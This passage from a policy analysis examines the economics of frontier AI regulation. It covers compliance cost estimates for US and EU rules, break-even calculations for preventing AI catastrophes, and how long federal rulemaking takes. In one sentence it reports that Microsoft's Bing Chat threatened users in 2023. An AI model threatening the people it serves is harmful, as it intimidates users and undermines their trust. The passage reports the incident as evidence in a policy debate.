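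None of the three offered its own estimate. They had an obvious interest in a high one, but 333 hours does look low given the Chamber's list, since it allows only about 80 hours per quarterly report, shared among half a dozen teams. The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the lowest possible average. If the 5,000-hour total is right and only five companies qualify, they would average 1,000 hours each.

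Commerce had sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. It could have gotten better evidence by asking how long they took to answer, but it gave no such figures in the proposal.

The proposal rested on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the order as "now-repealed". The quarterly reports never became a requirement, so nobody could record how many hours they took.

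### Asking language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to check the official figures by telling ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. He asked them how many hours it would take to comply with the Commerce and California rules (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*).

| Rule, first year | Official hours per firm | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
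|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California automated-decision duties | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, against the official 120.

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but his first-year results don't strongly support this. For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's was close to it, and Claude's was four times ChatGPT's. The models may also have been estimating something different. California's 120 hours cover only the work added to existing law, whereas a model asked to act as a compliance officer might well count all the compliance work. A better test would first ask the models to estimate the costs of old rules whose real costs are known.

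For risk assessments in later years, all three models gave estimates of roughly 40% or more of the first-year hours, while California assumed 15% to 30%. Businesses change their products and uses of data all the time, so California's assumption looks low.

Rinehart also calculated ten-year totals for California's rules, and these appear to be ten times too high. He gives $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated-decision duties. At his discount rate of 2%, the official yearly figures add up to about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion over ten years. His other totals are too high by the same factor, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. In his most extreme case, every business hires outside engineers at $395 an hour to meet the automated-decision duties. He puts the ten-year cost of this at $210 billion, but it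 should be about $21 billion.

His criticism of the official wages does not depend on those totals. Many small firms have no compliance staff and would have to hire a consultant. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, California's 120 hours would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768.

### Costs that do not appear in the hours

All these estimates measure paperwork, which is most of the cost of a rule that only requires reports but may be a tiny part of the cost of a rule that can delay or block a model.

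Suppose a new model is worth $1.2 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces, after subtracting what they pay for it. If a rule requires tests that delay its release by two months, users lose $200 million and the developer loses revenue as well. The $30,000 cost of quarterly reports is negligible next to these losses. But to estimate the cost of delay, the agency would need to know how much better the new model is, before anyone has used it, and whether the tests would delay the release. If the developer can run them while it finishes other work, the delay may be only a few days.

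Frontier Economics tried to include some of these wider effects in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government. The consultancy compared a new central AI regulator, and changes to existing regulators' rules, with no new AI rules. In its model, banning products reduced the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. The consultants warned that even this could understate the loss, because other industries use AI to make their own products and the model excluded effects on research. They also found that extra sales could offset some of the costs if regulation made customers trust AI more, but they had little evidence about the size of that effect.

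Wages can also understate what a developer gives up when it assigns its best researchers to compliance. When a researcher spends a month answering regulators' questions, the company pays a month's salary and also loses whatever that person would otherwise have invented. This loss matters more at a company racing to release a model than at one with staff to spare.

Effects on competition are also hard to measure in hours of work. Much compliance work costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. Size thresholds reduce this problem. Before SIIA raised its concern about start-ups, Commerce had already argued that only "well-resourced technology companies" could reach 10^26 operations. But a threshold can discourage a growing company from crossing it. A rule that binds only American developers may also help their foreign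 rivals.

**Leaving these effects out can determine how much analysis a rule receives.** In 2024, the threshold for a full impact analysis was $200 million a year. Even at $395 an hour, Commerce's rule would have needed more than 500,000 hours of work a year to reach it, about a hundred times the department's estimate. A single delayed release could push a testing rule with similar paperwork over the threshold.

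### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The best-known estimate of what AI regulation costs in Europe came from misusing someone else's figures. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the proposed Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. News outlets widely repeated the estimate.

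Mueller's estimate of €31 billion drew on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had carried out with two consultancies for the European Commission. That study put compliance at up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment. The figure was meant only for high-risk systems, which the researchers expected to be about 10% of the total, and only for companies that did none of the required work already. Counting only high-risk systems would reduce the estimate to about €3 billion.

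They also disputed the claim in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller probably added the top of that range to one year's maintenance. A firm that already had such a system would pay much less.

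Mueller defended including quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had it, so counting it would be "misleading". This part of the dispute is about the baseline, and neither side had good data on how many companies had such procedures. CEPS is clearly right about the use of the 17%.

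*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both the 17% and the €400,000 figures despite the correction, though as upper limits. A newer estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, puts compliance with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, about the same as the corrected version of Mueller's figure for five years. The estimate is reported in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that calls for the EU to postpone the Act's deadlines.

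### Frontier duties as a share of development cost

All those European figures mainly concern high-risk uses such as recruitment. For frontier models, the most detailed estimate is still The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which put compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model. The Future Society, a non-profit that was campaigning for strict rules at the time, estimated three costs for each model:

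- **Internal testing.** Five additional staff would work for three months on San Francisco salaries, costing about €362,500. Larger models would take longer, up to €644,000 for one trained with 10^26 operations.
- **External testing.** This would cost between €101,000 and €410,000, depending on the model's size. The estimate came from experts and from costs in other regulated industries, since there was no established market for such tests.
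- **Documentation and quality management.** This would cost €360,000 whatever the model's size.

Compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, compared with an investment of almost €2 billion. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it would cost about €0.8 million, compared with an investment of €61 million. The fixed cost of documentation alone is 0.02% of the investment in the larger model and 0.59% in the smaller one.

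These percentages look especially small because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. Dividing that price among several models would make compliance a larger share of each model's cost. The analysis used the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which differs from the final Act. It left out the cost of fixing problems found in testing and assumed no loss from delay.

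Some of its other assumptions probably made the estimate too high. It used salaries two to three times European levels and assumed that all five staff would be hired in addition to the company's existing safety testers. Companies also already do some of the required work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found precedents for measures in the draft EU code. Where companies follow those documents, that work is part of the baseline.

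Later writers have generally agreed that large developers can afford compliance, but they offer informed opinions, with no new calculations or measurements. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected compliance costs to be a small fraction of development costs. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged the code's most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies".

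Development costs have meanwhile grown. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training programmes in 2026, and one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. If a 2026 model costs $500 million to develop, spending $1.5 million on compliance would add 0.3%. Even if the true compliance cost were ten times higher, it would add only 3%.

The industry groups may therefore have been right that Commerce's estimate was much too low, but the reports would still have been cheap for the companies. Paperwork costs give little reason to reject reporting or testing duties for frontier developers. A serious economic argument against such duties would have to rely on delay, lost uses or weaker competition, the costs that the published estimates measure worst.

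### How past estimates turned out

Nobody can yet compare the predicted and actual costs of a frontier AI rule, but economists have done this for older rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

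The reasons for the forecasting errors matter for AI rules. For rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, the forecast cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, was often about right, with errors in both directions. The agencies overestimated total costs mainly because the rules changed less than expected, either because agencies had misjudged the baseline or because some firms had not complied. In those cases the benefits may also have fallen short, so a low final cost does not necessarily mean that a rule was good value.

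New technology also made compliance cheaper than expected, especially where firms could choose their own methods. AI might similarly reduce the cost of compliance paperwork. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will have to automate compliance, and *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, considers what automation would mean for the timing of regulation.

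These comparisons cover only rules that someone later studied, in industries with physical equipment and established suppliers. Industry groups tend to suggest that official estimates are always too low, and the comparisons give reason to doubt that. They do not show that an estimate for a new kind of safety test will be too high.

Estimates of paperwork also have a poor record. Rinehart describes a 2018 audit of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that 76 gave hours but no dollar cost, as Commerce later did. One agency had underestimated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated it by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' internal reviewers had missed both errors.

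## Can the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe be calculated?

An agency can estimate how many lives better brakes would save because it has records of past crashes. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so an agency can't calculate the benefit of preventing one the same way. It can still calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover a rule's cost. A cheap rule against a disaster that could kill a million people looks worthwhile unless it does almost nothing to reduce the risk. For an expensive rule or a smaller disaster, the conclusion depends on guesses.

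The calculation starts from expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability:

Yearly benefit = reduction in yearly probability × harm

If a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, its expected benefit is $100 million a year. In most years the rule will seem to have achieved nothing, because the disaster would not have happened even without it.

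### Why both numbers are hard to know

Experts have published many estimates of the danger, but the estimates shift with how the question is asked. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note that minor wording changes in an earlier survey shifted researchers' answers by an implausible amount.

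An agency also needs to know how much a particular rule would change the probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might expect a testing rule to halve it, or might expect the tests to miss the dangerous behaviour and leave the risk at 9.99%. The effect depends on enforcement too. If only half of the developers comply, the rule has to work twice as well on those who do to achieve the same reduction.

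The harm is just as uncertain. An AI-assisted attack on hospital computers might kill dozens of people, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. Some researchers fear that humanity could lose control of AI and die out. In principle the agency should estimate a probability for each outcome and add up the results. It also has to decide whose deaths to count, since the current version of Circular A-4 focuses on people in the United States.

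### Valuing lives and future harm

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. The value is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, which agencies estimate mainly from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $13 million. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. Its figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

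This method suits a rule that slightly reduces everyone's risk, even if the deaths would all happen at once. It works less well for large risks, because people cannot pay more than they have. Adding up individual deaths also leaves out whatever else a society loses when it collapses.

Discounting at the official rates of 3% and 7% makes no difference when a rule's yearly cost pays for protection in the same year, as in the example below.

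### A break-even example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a rule costs $150 million a year, far more than the published estimates of paperwork costs for frontier developers, and the agency values a life at $13 million. Ignoring injuries and property damage, the calculation is:

Required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (deaths × value of a statistical life)

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Harm | Required reduction in yearly probability |
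|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 billion | 12 percentage points |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 0.12 percentage points, or 1 in 870 |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 1 in 87,000 |
| 330 million, about the whole US population | $4.3 quadrillion | 1 in 29 million |

**The result depends mainly on the assumed severity.** Replacing the Department of Transportation's lowest value of life for 2021 with its highest changes the required reduction by a factor of 2.4. Moving from 10,000 deaths to a million changes it by a factor of 100, and the agency has no data to determine which disaster it should assume. An official could therefore pick the higher or lower death toll depending on whether they wanted the rule.

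If the rule removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, it breaks even when the risk without the rule is about 1.2% a year, or 11% over a decade. Many sensible people would doubt that the risk is that high. For a disaster that kills a million, a risk of about 0.1% over a decade is enough.

Expensive rules are much harder to justify by the same arithmetic. Suppose a strict licensing scheme delayed AI benefits worth 1% of US output, or about $300 billion, by one year. To break even, it would have to cut the probability of the million-death disaster by 2.3 percentage points that year. It could never break even by preventing only the smaller disaster, which would do $130 billion of harm.

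### Rules that only produce information

A duty to report incidents prevents nothing by itself. It helps if a report reveals a serious problem that people would otherwise have missed, and if someone then fixes the problem in time:

Reduction in probability = chance that reports reveal such a problem × chance that someone fixes it in time × chance that it would otherwise have caused a catastrophe

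Suppose these chances are 5% a year, 50% and 1 in 1,000. The reporting rule then cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 40,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, this reduction is worth $325 million a year, about twice the $150 million cost. If it would kill 10,000, the benefit is about $3 million a year. In both cases, fixing the problems would add to the cost.

If the agency has too few staff to read most of the reports, and the chance of a timely fix falls to 10%, the benefit in the million-death case drops to $65 million and no longer covers the rule's cost. An impact analysis that leaves out the agency's ability to use information may therefore support a rule that achieves little.

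Reports can also show that a danger is smaller than people feared, which could lead the government to repeal an expensive rule or decide against adopting one. The formula leaves this out, so it understates the value of information.

### How security agencies have done it

Terrorism presents a similar problem, because large attacks are rare and attackers adapt to defences. American security agencies have often used break-even analysis for this reason. In a 2008 article, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation applied it to a rule requiring travellers to carry passports or similar documents at land borders. They used a commercial risk model to put expected US losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would break even if it cut those losses by 7% to 13%. When they halved the assumed risk of terrorism, the required cut doubled.

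*Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a more recent case and closer to AI incident reporting. It would require organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost $2.6 billion. That is about $245 million a year discounted at 2%, with a range from $225 million to $415 million.

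CISA described the benefits in words. It said that earlier warnings would help companies repair weaknesses before attackers used them, and that reports would help the police find criminals. To support describing the benefits this way, it cited Circular A-4 and an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the limits of quantification. It also presented data on past losses from cyber incidents.

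Dividing CISA's total of $2.6 billion by the number of reports gives a rough break-even figure: each report would have to prevent about $12,400 of harm on average. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in 2021. If one report in 350 prevented a loss of that size, the rule would pay for itself. This seems achievable, though CISA had little direct evidence for it. Its best evidence was a study by the security company Bitsight, which found that organisations were 4.7 times as likely to fix a weakness quickly if CISA had issued a warning about it. Part of that difference may be because CISA warns about the most urgent weaknesses, which organisations would hurry to fix anyway.

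The government would spend $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion on staff and technology to receive, analyse and share the reports. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year once the system was running. A frontier AI rule would cover far fewer companies, but someone would still have to read their reports.

CISA's final rule went to OIRA on October 1, 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. Cyberattacks are common enough that CISA may be able to check within a few years whether losses have fallen. A regulator of frontier AI could not check a reduction of 1 in 87,000 this way and would have to rely on reports of smaller failures, which are useful only if those failures have the same causes as large ones.

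### What Circular A-4 advises

The 2003 circular, now in force again, tells agencies to state their assumptions, test how the result changes when those assumptions change, and use probability distributions where they can. The White House's *Circular A-4 Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, lists evaluating unquantified effects and describing uncertainty as separate steps after discounting. Besides break-even analysis, the 2003 circular suggests that an agency short of data consider postponing the decision, while weighing the costs of delay.

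This advice is sensible but gives agencies little help when probabilities cannot be quantified, which is the case that matters here. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls such probabilities a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and describes the 2003 guidance on them as vague. An agency that follows the circular will produce something like the table above, which the circular treats as one aid to judgement. Sunstein goes further and would let break-even analysis settle most cases where an agency cannot fully quantify costs and benefits. That is reasonable for the cyber rule, where people can form a view about $12,400 per report, but much less so for frontier AI, because hardly anyone has a well-founded view on whether a rule cuts a risk by 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 870,000.

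### How much weight should the worst case get?

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who studied climate change, argued in 2009 that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis however unlikely they are. Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only five times less likely. The probability is then 1 in 5,000 for a disaster that kills 100,000 people and 1 in 25,000 for one that kills a million. The expected deaths are 10, 20 and 40, so the worst disaster considered always contributes the most. If each tenfold increase made a disaster 20 times less likely, the expected deaths would be 10, 5 and 2.5, and the worst disaster would contribute the least.

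An agency cannot determine which pattern is right from records of ordinary AI failures. Weitzman proved that under certain strong assumptions the expected loss is infinite, which would justify almost any precaution. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, have disputed how widely those assumptions apply. An agency that puts a finite value on life also limits the possible loss, for example to the $4.3 quadrillion in the table. Weitzman's argument therefore supports publishing results for several levels of severity more than it supports accepting any price for safety.

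Sunstein, who ran OIRA under Barack Obama, rejects a general duty to take precautions because precautions carry risks of their own. Blocking an AI system might prevent an accident but also delay a cure. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and later work, he accepts giving priority to the worst case when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not cost too much or create a comparable danger. An incident-reporting duty for a few wealthy companies easily meets these conditions. A halt to frontier development might not, since it could cost a great deal and let less careful developers take the lead.

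Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) take precaution further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without scientific agreement on its probability. If they are right, doing nothing is unlawful, but a government would still need some comparison of costs to choose between a reporting duty and a ban.

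Richard Posner, then a federal judge, suggested working backwards from spending to risk in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the harm the disaster would do gives the probability that would justify the spending. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. A government that spent $150 million a year to prevent it would be acting as if the yearly risk were 1 in 4 million. Officials who believed the risk was much higher would have to explain why they spent so little, though they might have a good reason, such as not knowing of any useful way to spend more.

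### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

Some people argue for spending more to reduce catastrophic risk because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, even if it counts only benefits to Americans.

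"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. If the package cuts the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, it saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

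Most of these assumptions are cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But the calculation depends on the reduction in probability, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar that seems plausible to them. If the reduction is 0.05 points instead of 0.1 and the other cautious assumptions are unchanged, the benefits fall to $323 billion, which is less than the package costs.

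Their result also applies more to pandemics than to AI, because most of the money would go to biological defences. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that spending would break even if it cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a good argument for funding research, but a binding rule needs a further argument because, unlike a research grant, it can delay useful products.

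Jones reaches much larger numbers. He assumes that the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, that society could eliminate half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Valuing a life at $10 million and giving no weight to future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or the spending ineffective.

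The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, spending that share for ten years would total about $134,000 per person. It would cut the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones seems to have measured the value of life in years of income but counted ten years of spending as one. With consistent units, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety on his baseline assumptions, so the best level of spending would be zero.

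Jones's simpler point holds despite this problem. At official values, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, so a measure that removed much of the risk at low cost would be worth far more than it cost. Whether such measures exist is a question about AI safety that can't be settled by economics. A well-designed test might reduce risk far more per dollar than Jones assumes for spending in general, or it might not reduce it at all. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

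Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what society should pay to eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI. Even at a probability of 1%, in line with the views of the AI researcher and sceptic Yann LeCun, the estimate is at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. The baseline scenario assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would also destroy a very rich future. Any agency that used that assumption in an impact analysis would face opposition, and no real rule removes the whole risk.

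### Should governments wait and learn?

All these calculations assume a single decision, but a government can act a little now and more later. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause serious harm, some of it irreversible, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the potential harm grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly.

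Suppose, using made-up figures, that wide use of a new model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year but carries a 2% chance of irreversible harm worth $10 trillion. Waiting a year would cost $100 billion. If a year of tests and limited use has an even chance of revealing the danger in time, waiting prevents an expected $100 billion of harm and so breaks even. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of revealing the danger in time is higher than that.

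The conclusion depends on how society learns. The economist Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better when society learns from adoption itself, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. With frontier AI, society can learn both from adoption and from testing before release. Ordinary use reveals common failures, but tests before release should look for a failure that could kill a million people. This favours staged release, where a small group uses a model first, over both a long ban and an immediate launch.

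Gan's own model suggests that an agency can sometimes choose between policies without knowing the probability of disaster. Gan asks whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on stronger models. The model's risks are assumptions that Gan describes as judgements, not estimates. Shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version and from 25% to 14% in the other. In both versions, this policy does almost as well as the best one Gan tested. An agency comparing two kinds of safety test might similarly be able to show that one is better without settling how dangerous AI is.

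John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments should support research on safe AI instead of restricting the technology. He thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce worldwide and would let less scrupulous countries take the lead. AI could also help people predict and prevent other disasters, so slowing it down means giving up some safety as well as wealth.

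A very low threshold is a serious problem for break-even analysis because it applies to harms as well as benefits. If a rule is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of a million deaths by 1 in 87,000, it is harmful when it raises that risk by the same amount, for example by moving development abroad. Nobody can measure changes in risk that small. McGinnis's argument is strongest against bans and long delays, which could move a lot of development. It is much weaker against reporting duties, since a company is unlikely to leave the country to avoid paperwork that costs a tiny fraction of its budget.

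### Invented probabilities and missing evidence

Many people object to such calculations because the probabilities are made up. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI "not meaningful", since there are no past data to check the estimates against. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote this view to dispute the conclusions people draw from it.

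The Environmental Protection Agency raised a similar objection in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its gas-turbine limits. According to legal commentary in Mondaq (2026), the agency said it would look for other techniques and meanwhile keep estimating the pollution avoided. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero, but according to the commentary, the Clean Air Act bases these limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, and does not require the agency to weigh costs against health benefits in dollars. The change therefore affected the published analysis but not the legal test for the limits.

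That is a fair answer to the harshest criticism, but it does not make the analysis more informative. Despite the uncertainty, the agency published an estimate that the rule would avoid between 15 and 296 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions in 2032. It could have published a range for health benefits too. Leaving out the benefits of a frontier AI rule would be worse, because an agency could report every hour of compliance work and nothing about the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent.

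The objection is still right about single estimates. An agency that announced a 0.4% yearly risk of catastrophe would be claiming to know something it does not. A break-even table avoids this by leaving the probability to the reader. The table is persuasive only when the required reduction in risk is far above or far below what informed people consider plausible. When the result falls in between, the agency should say that the table is inconclusive.

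Some people go further and argue that governments should wait for evidence of harm before regulating. Gavin Newsom partly relied on this argument in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's present law. Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence first can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose about their failures. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

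Cost-benefit review can create the same circular problem. OIRA asks the agency for evidence of a rule's benefits, but that evidence is in the companies' records, and the agency needs a rule to see them. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required developers to report the results of their safety tests, which would have helped the department estimate the benefits of any later rule.

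The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and a duty to report incidents hardly fits that description. The reply from Casper and colleagues is convincing for such duties, which cost little and are easy to repeal, but it does not justify a licensing scheme, where the possible losses are much larger and a mistake is harder to undo. An agency that introduces a reporting duty could state in advance which findings would lead it to propose stricter rules and which would lead it to drop the duty.

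## How long does review take, and can a court stop the rule afterwards?

A major federal rule takes about two and a half years to produce, and OIRA's two reviews usually account for about five months of that. Agencies spend most of the rest drafting the rule, preparing its impact analysis and answering public comments. Companies can challenge the finished rule in court, and a judge can strike it down because its analysis of costs and benefits is weak.

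| Stage | Formal requirement | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, impact analysis and answering comments | None, unless a statute sets a deadline | Almost two years |
| OIRA review (twice) | At most 90 days each, plus a possible 30 | About 75 days each |
| Public comment | 60 days in most cases | About 60 days |
| Wait before taking effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | The same |
| Lawsuit | None | Six months to more than three years in the cases below |

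### Where the time goes

OIRA has up to 90 days for each review, or 45 if it has already seen largely the same information. According to OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025), a memorandum to agencies, the period can be extended once by 30 days if the White House budget director approves or the head of the agency asks.

*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), the free-market think tank that publishes Crews's survey, gave a similar average for 2022. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 450 completed reviews in 2025 and 111 rules still waiting in early January 2026. That backlog is about three months' work at the 2025 pace, which is consistent with these estimates.

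An average of finished reviews leaves out rules still stuck in review. Steinzor (2013), in *Regulatory backlog threatens health and the environment*, counted 129 draft rules at OIRA, of which 58 had been there for more than 120 days and 33 for more than a year. A food-assistance proposal that OIRA received in October 2025 was still listed as pending at least eight months later. An agency may publish its rule once the review period expires, but its head would have to defy the president's own office to do so.

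Reviews can also be much faster. Tax rules have shorter agreed limits of 45 days or, in some cases, 10 business days. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found median reviews of 34 days for proposed tax rules and 21 days for final ones. But tax officials often briefed OIRA staff before submitting a complicated rule, and they kept no record of how long this took. Some of the review work may therefore have happened before the official review period began.

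In a sample of ten proposed tax rules, GAO found a median comment period of 61.5 days. One proposal received 11,050 comments, while four received five or fewer. GAO also found that AI-written comments make it harder for officials to spot duplicates. GAO notes that a major rule then has to wait another 60 days before it takes effect, which gives Congress time to consider overturning it.

A rule that makes developers report information needs an additional approval from OIRA. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 created the office to control how much information agencies demand from the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). The approval process can run alongside OIRA's review of the rule, so it need not add much time.

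The figure of two and a half years for the whole process comes from the campaign group Public Citizen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the group counted only economically significant rules, starting from each rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years on average. Rules that began with an advance notice, a request for the public's views before the agency proposes anything, took more than four years. Commerce might well want one for a subject as new as frontier AI.

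Two average OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to about seven months, which leaves almost two years for everything else. Abolishing OIRA's reviews but keeping the impact analysis would therefore shorten a typical major rulemaking by only about a sixth. The time spent on the analysis is harder to separate, because economists usually work on it while their colleagues draft the rule. The analysis is not especially expensive. In 1997, when prices were roughly half what they are now, the Congressional Budget Office examined 85 analyses and found that they cost about $570,000 on average, with a range from $14,000 to $6 million.

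All these figures leave out the time before an agency starts work. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* measures the time between a statute granting a new rulemaking power and the first draft rule that uses it, and finds that agencies routinely take years, even decades.

Leading AI developers released new models every few months in 2026. If a developer releases one every four months, seven or eight will appear during a typical major rulemaking, and OIRA's two reviews alone will take longer than one release cycle. This is a serious problem for a rule that prescribes particular tests. It matters much less for a rule that requires every large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, because that requirement does not depend on what the latest model can do.

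Slow rulemaking would also undermine any law that expires quickly. The House discussion draft has a three-year limit, so if Commerce took two and a half years to write the draft's transparency rules, they would be in force for six months.

### Does procedure freeze rulemaking?

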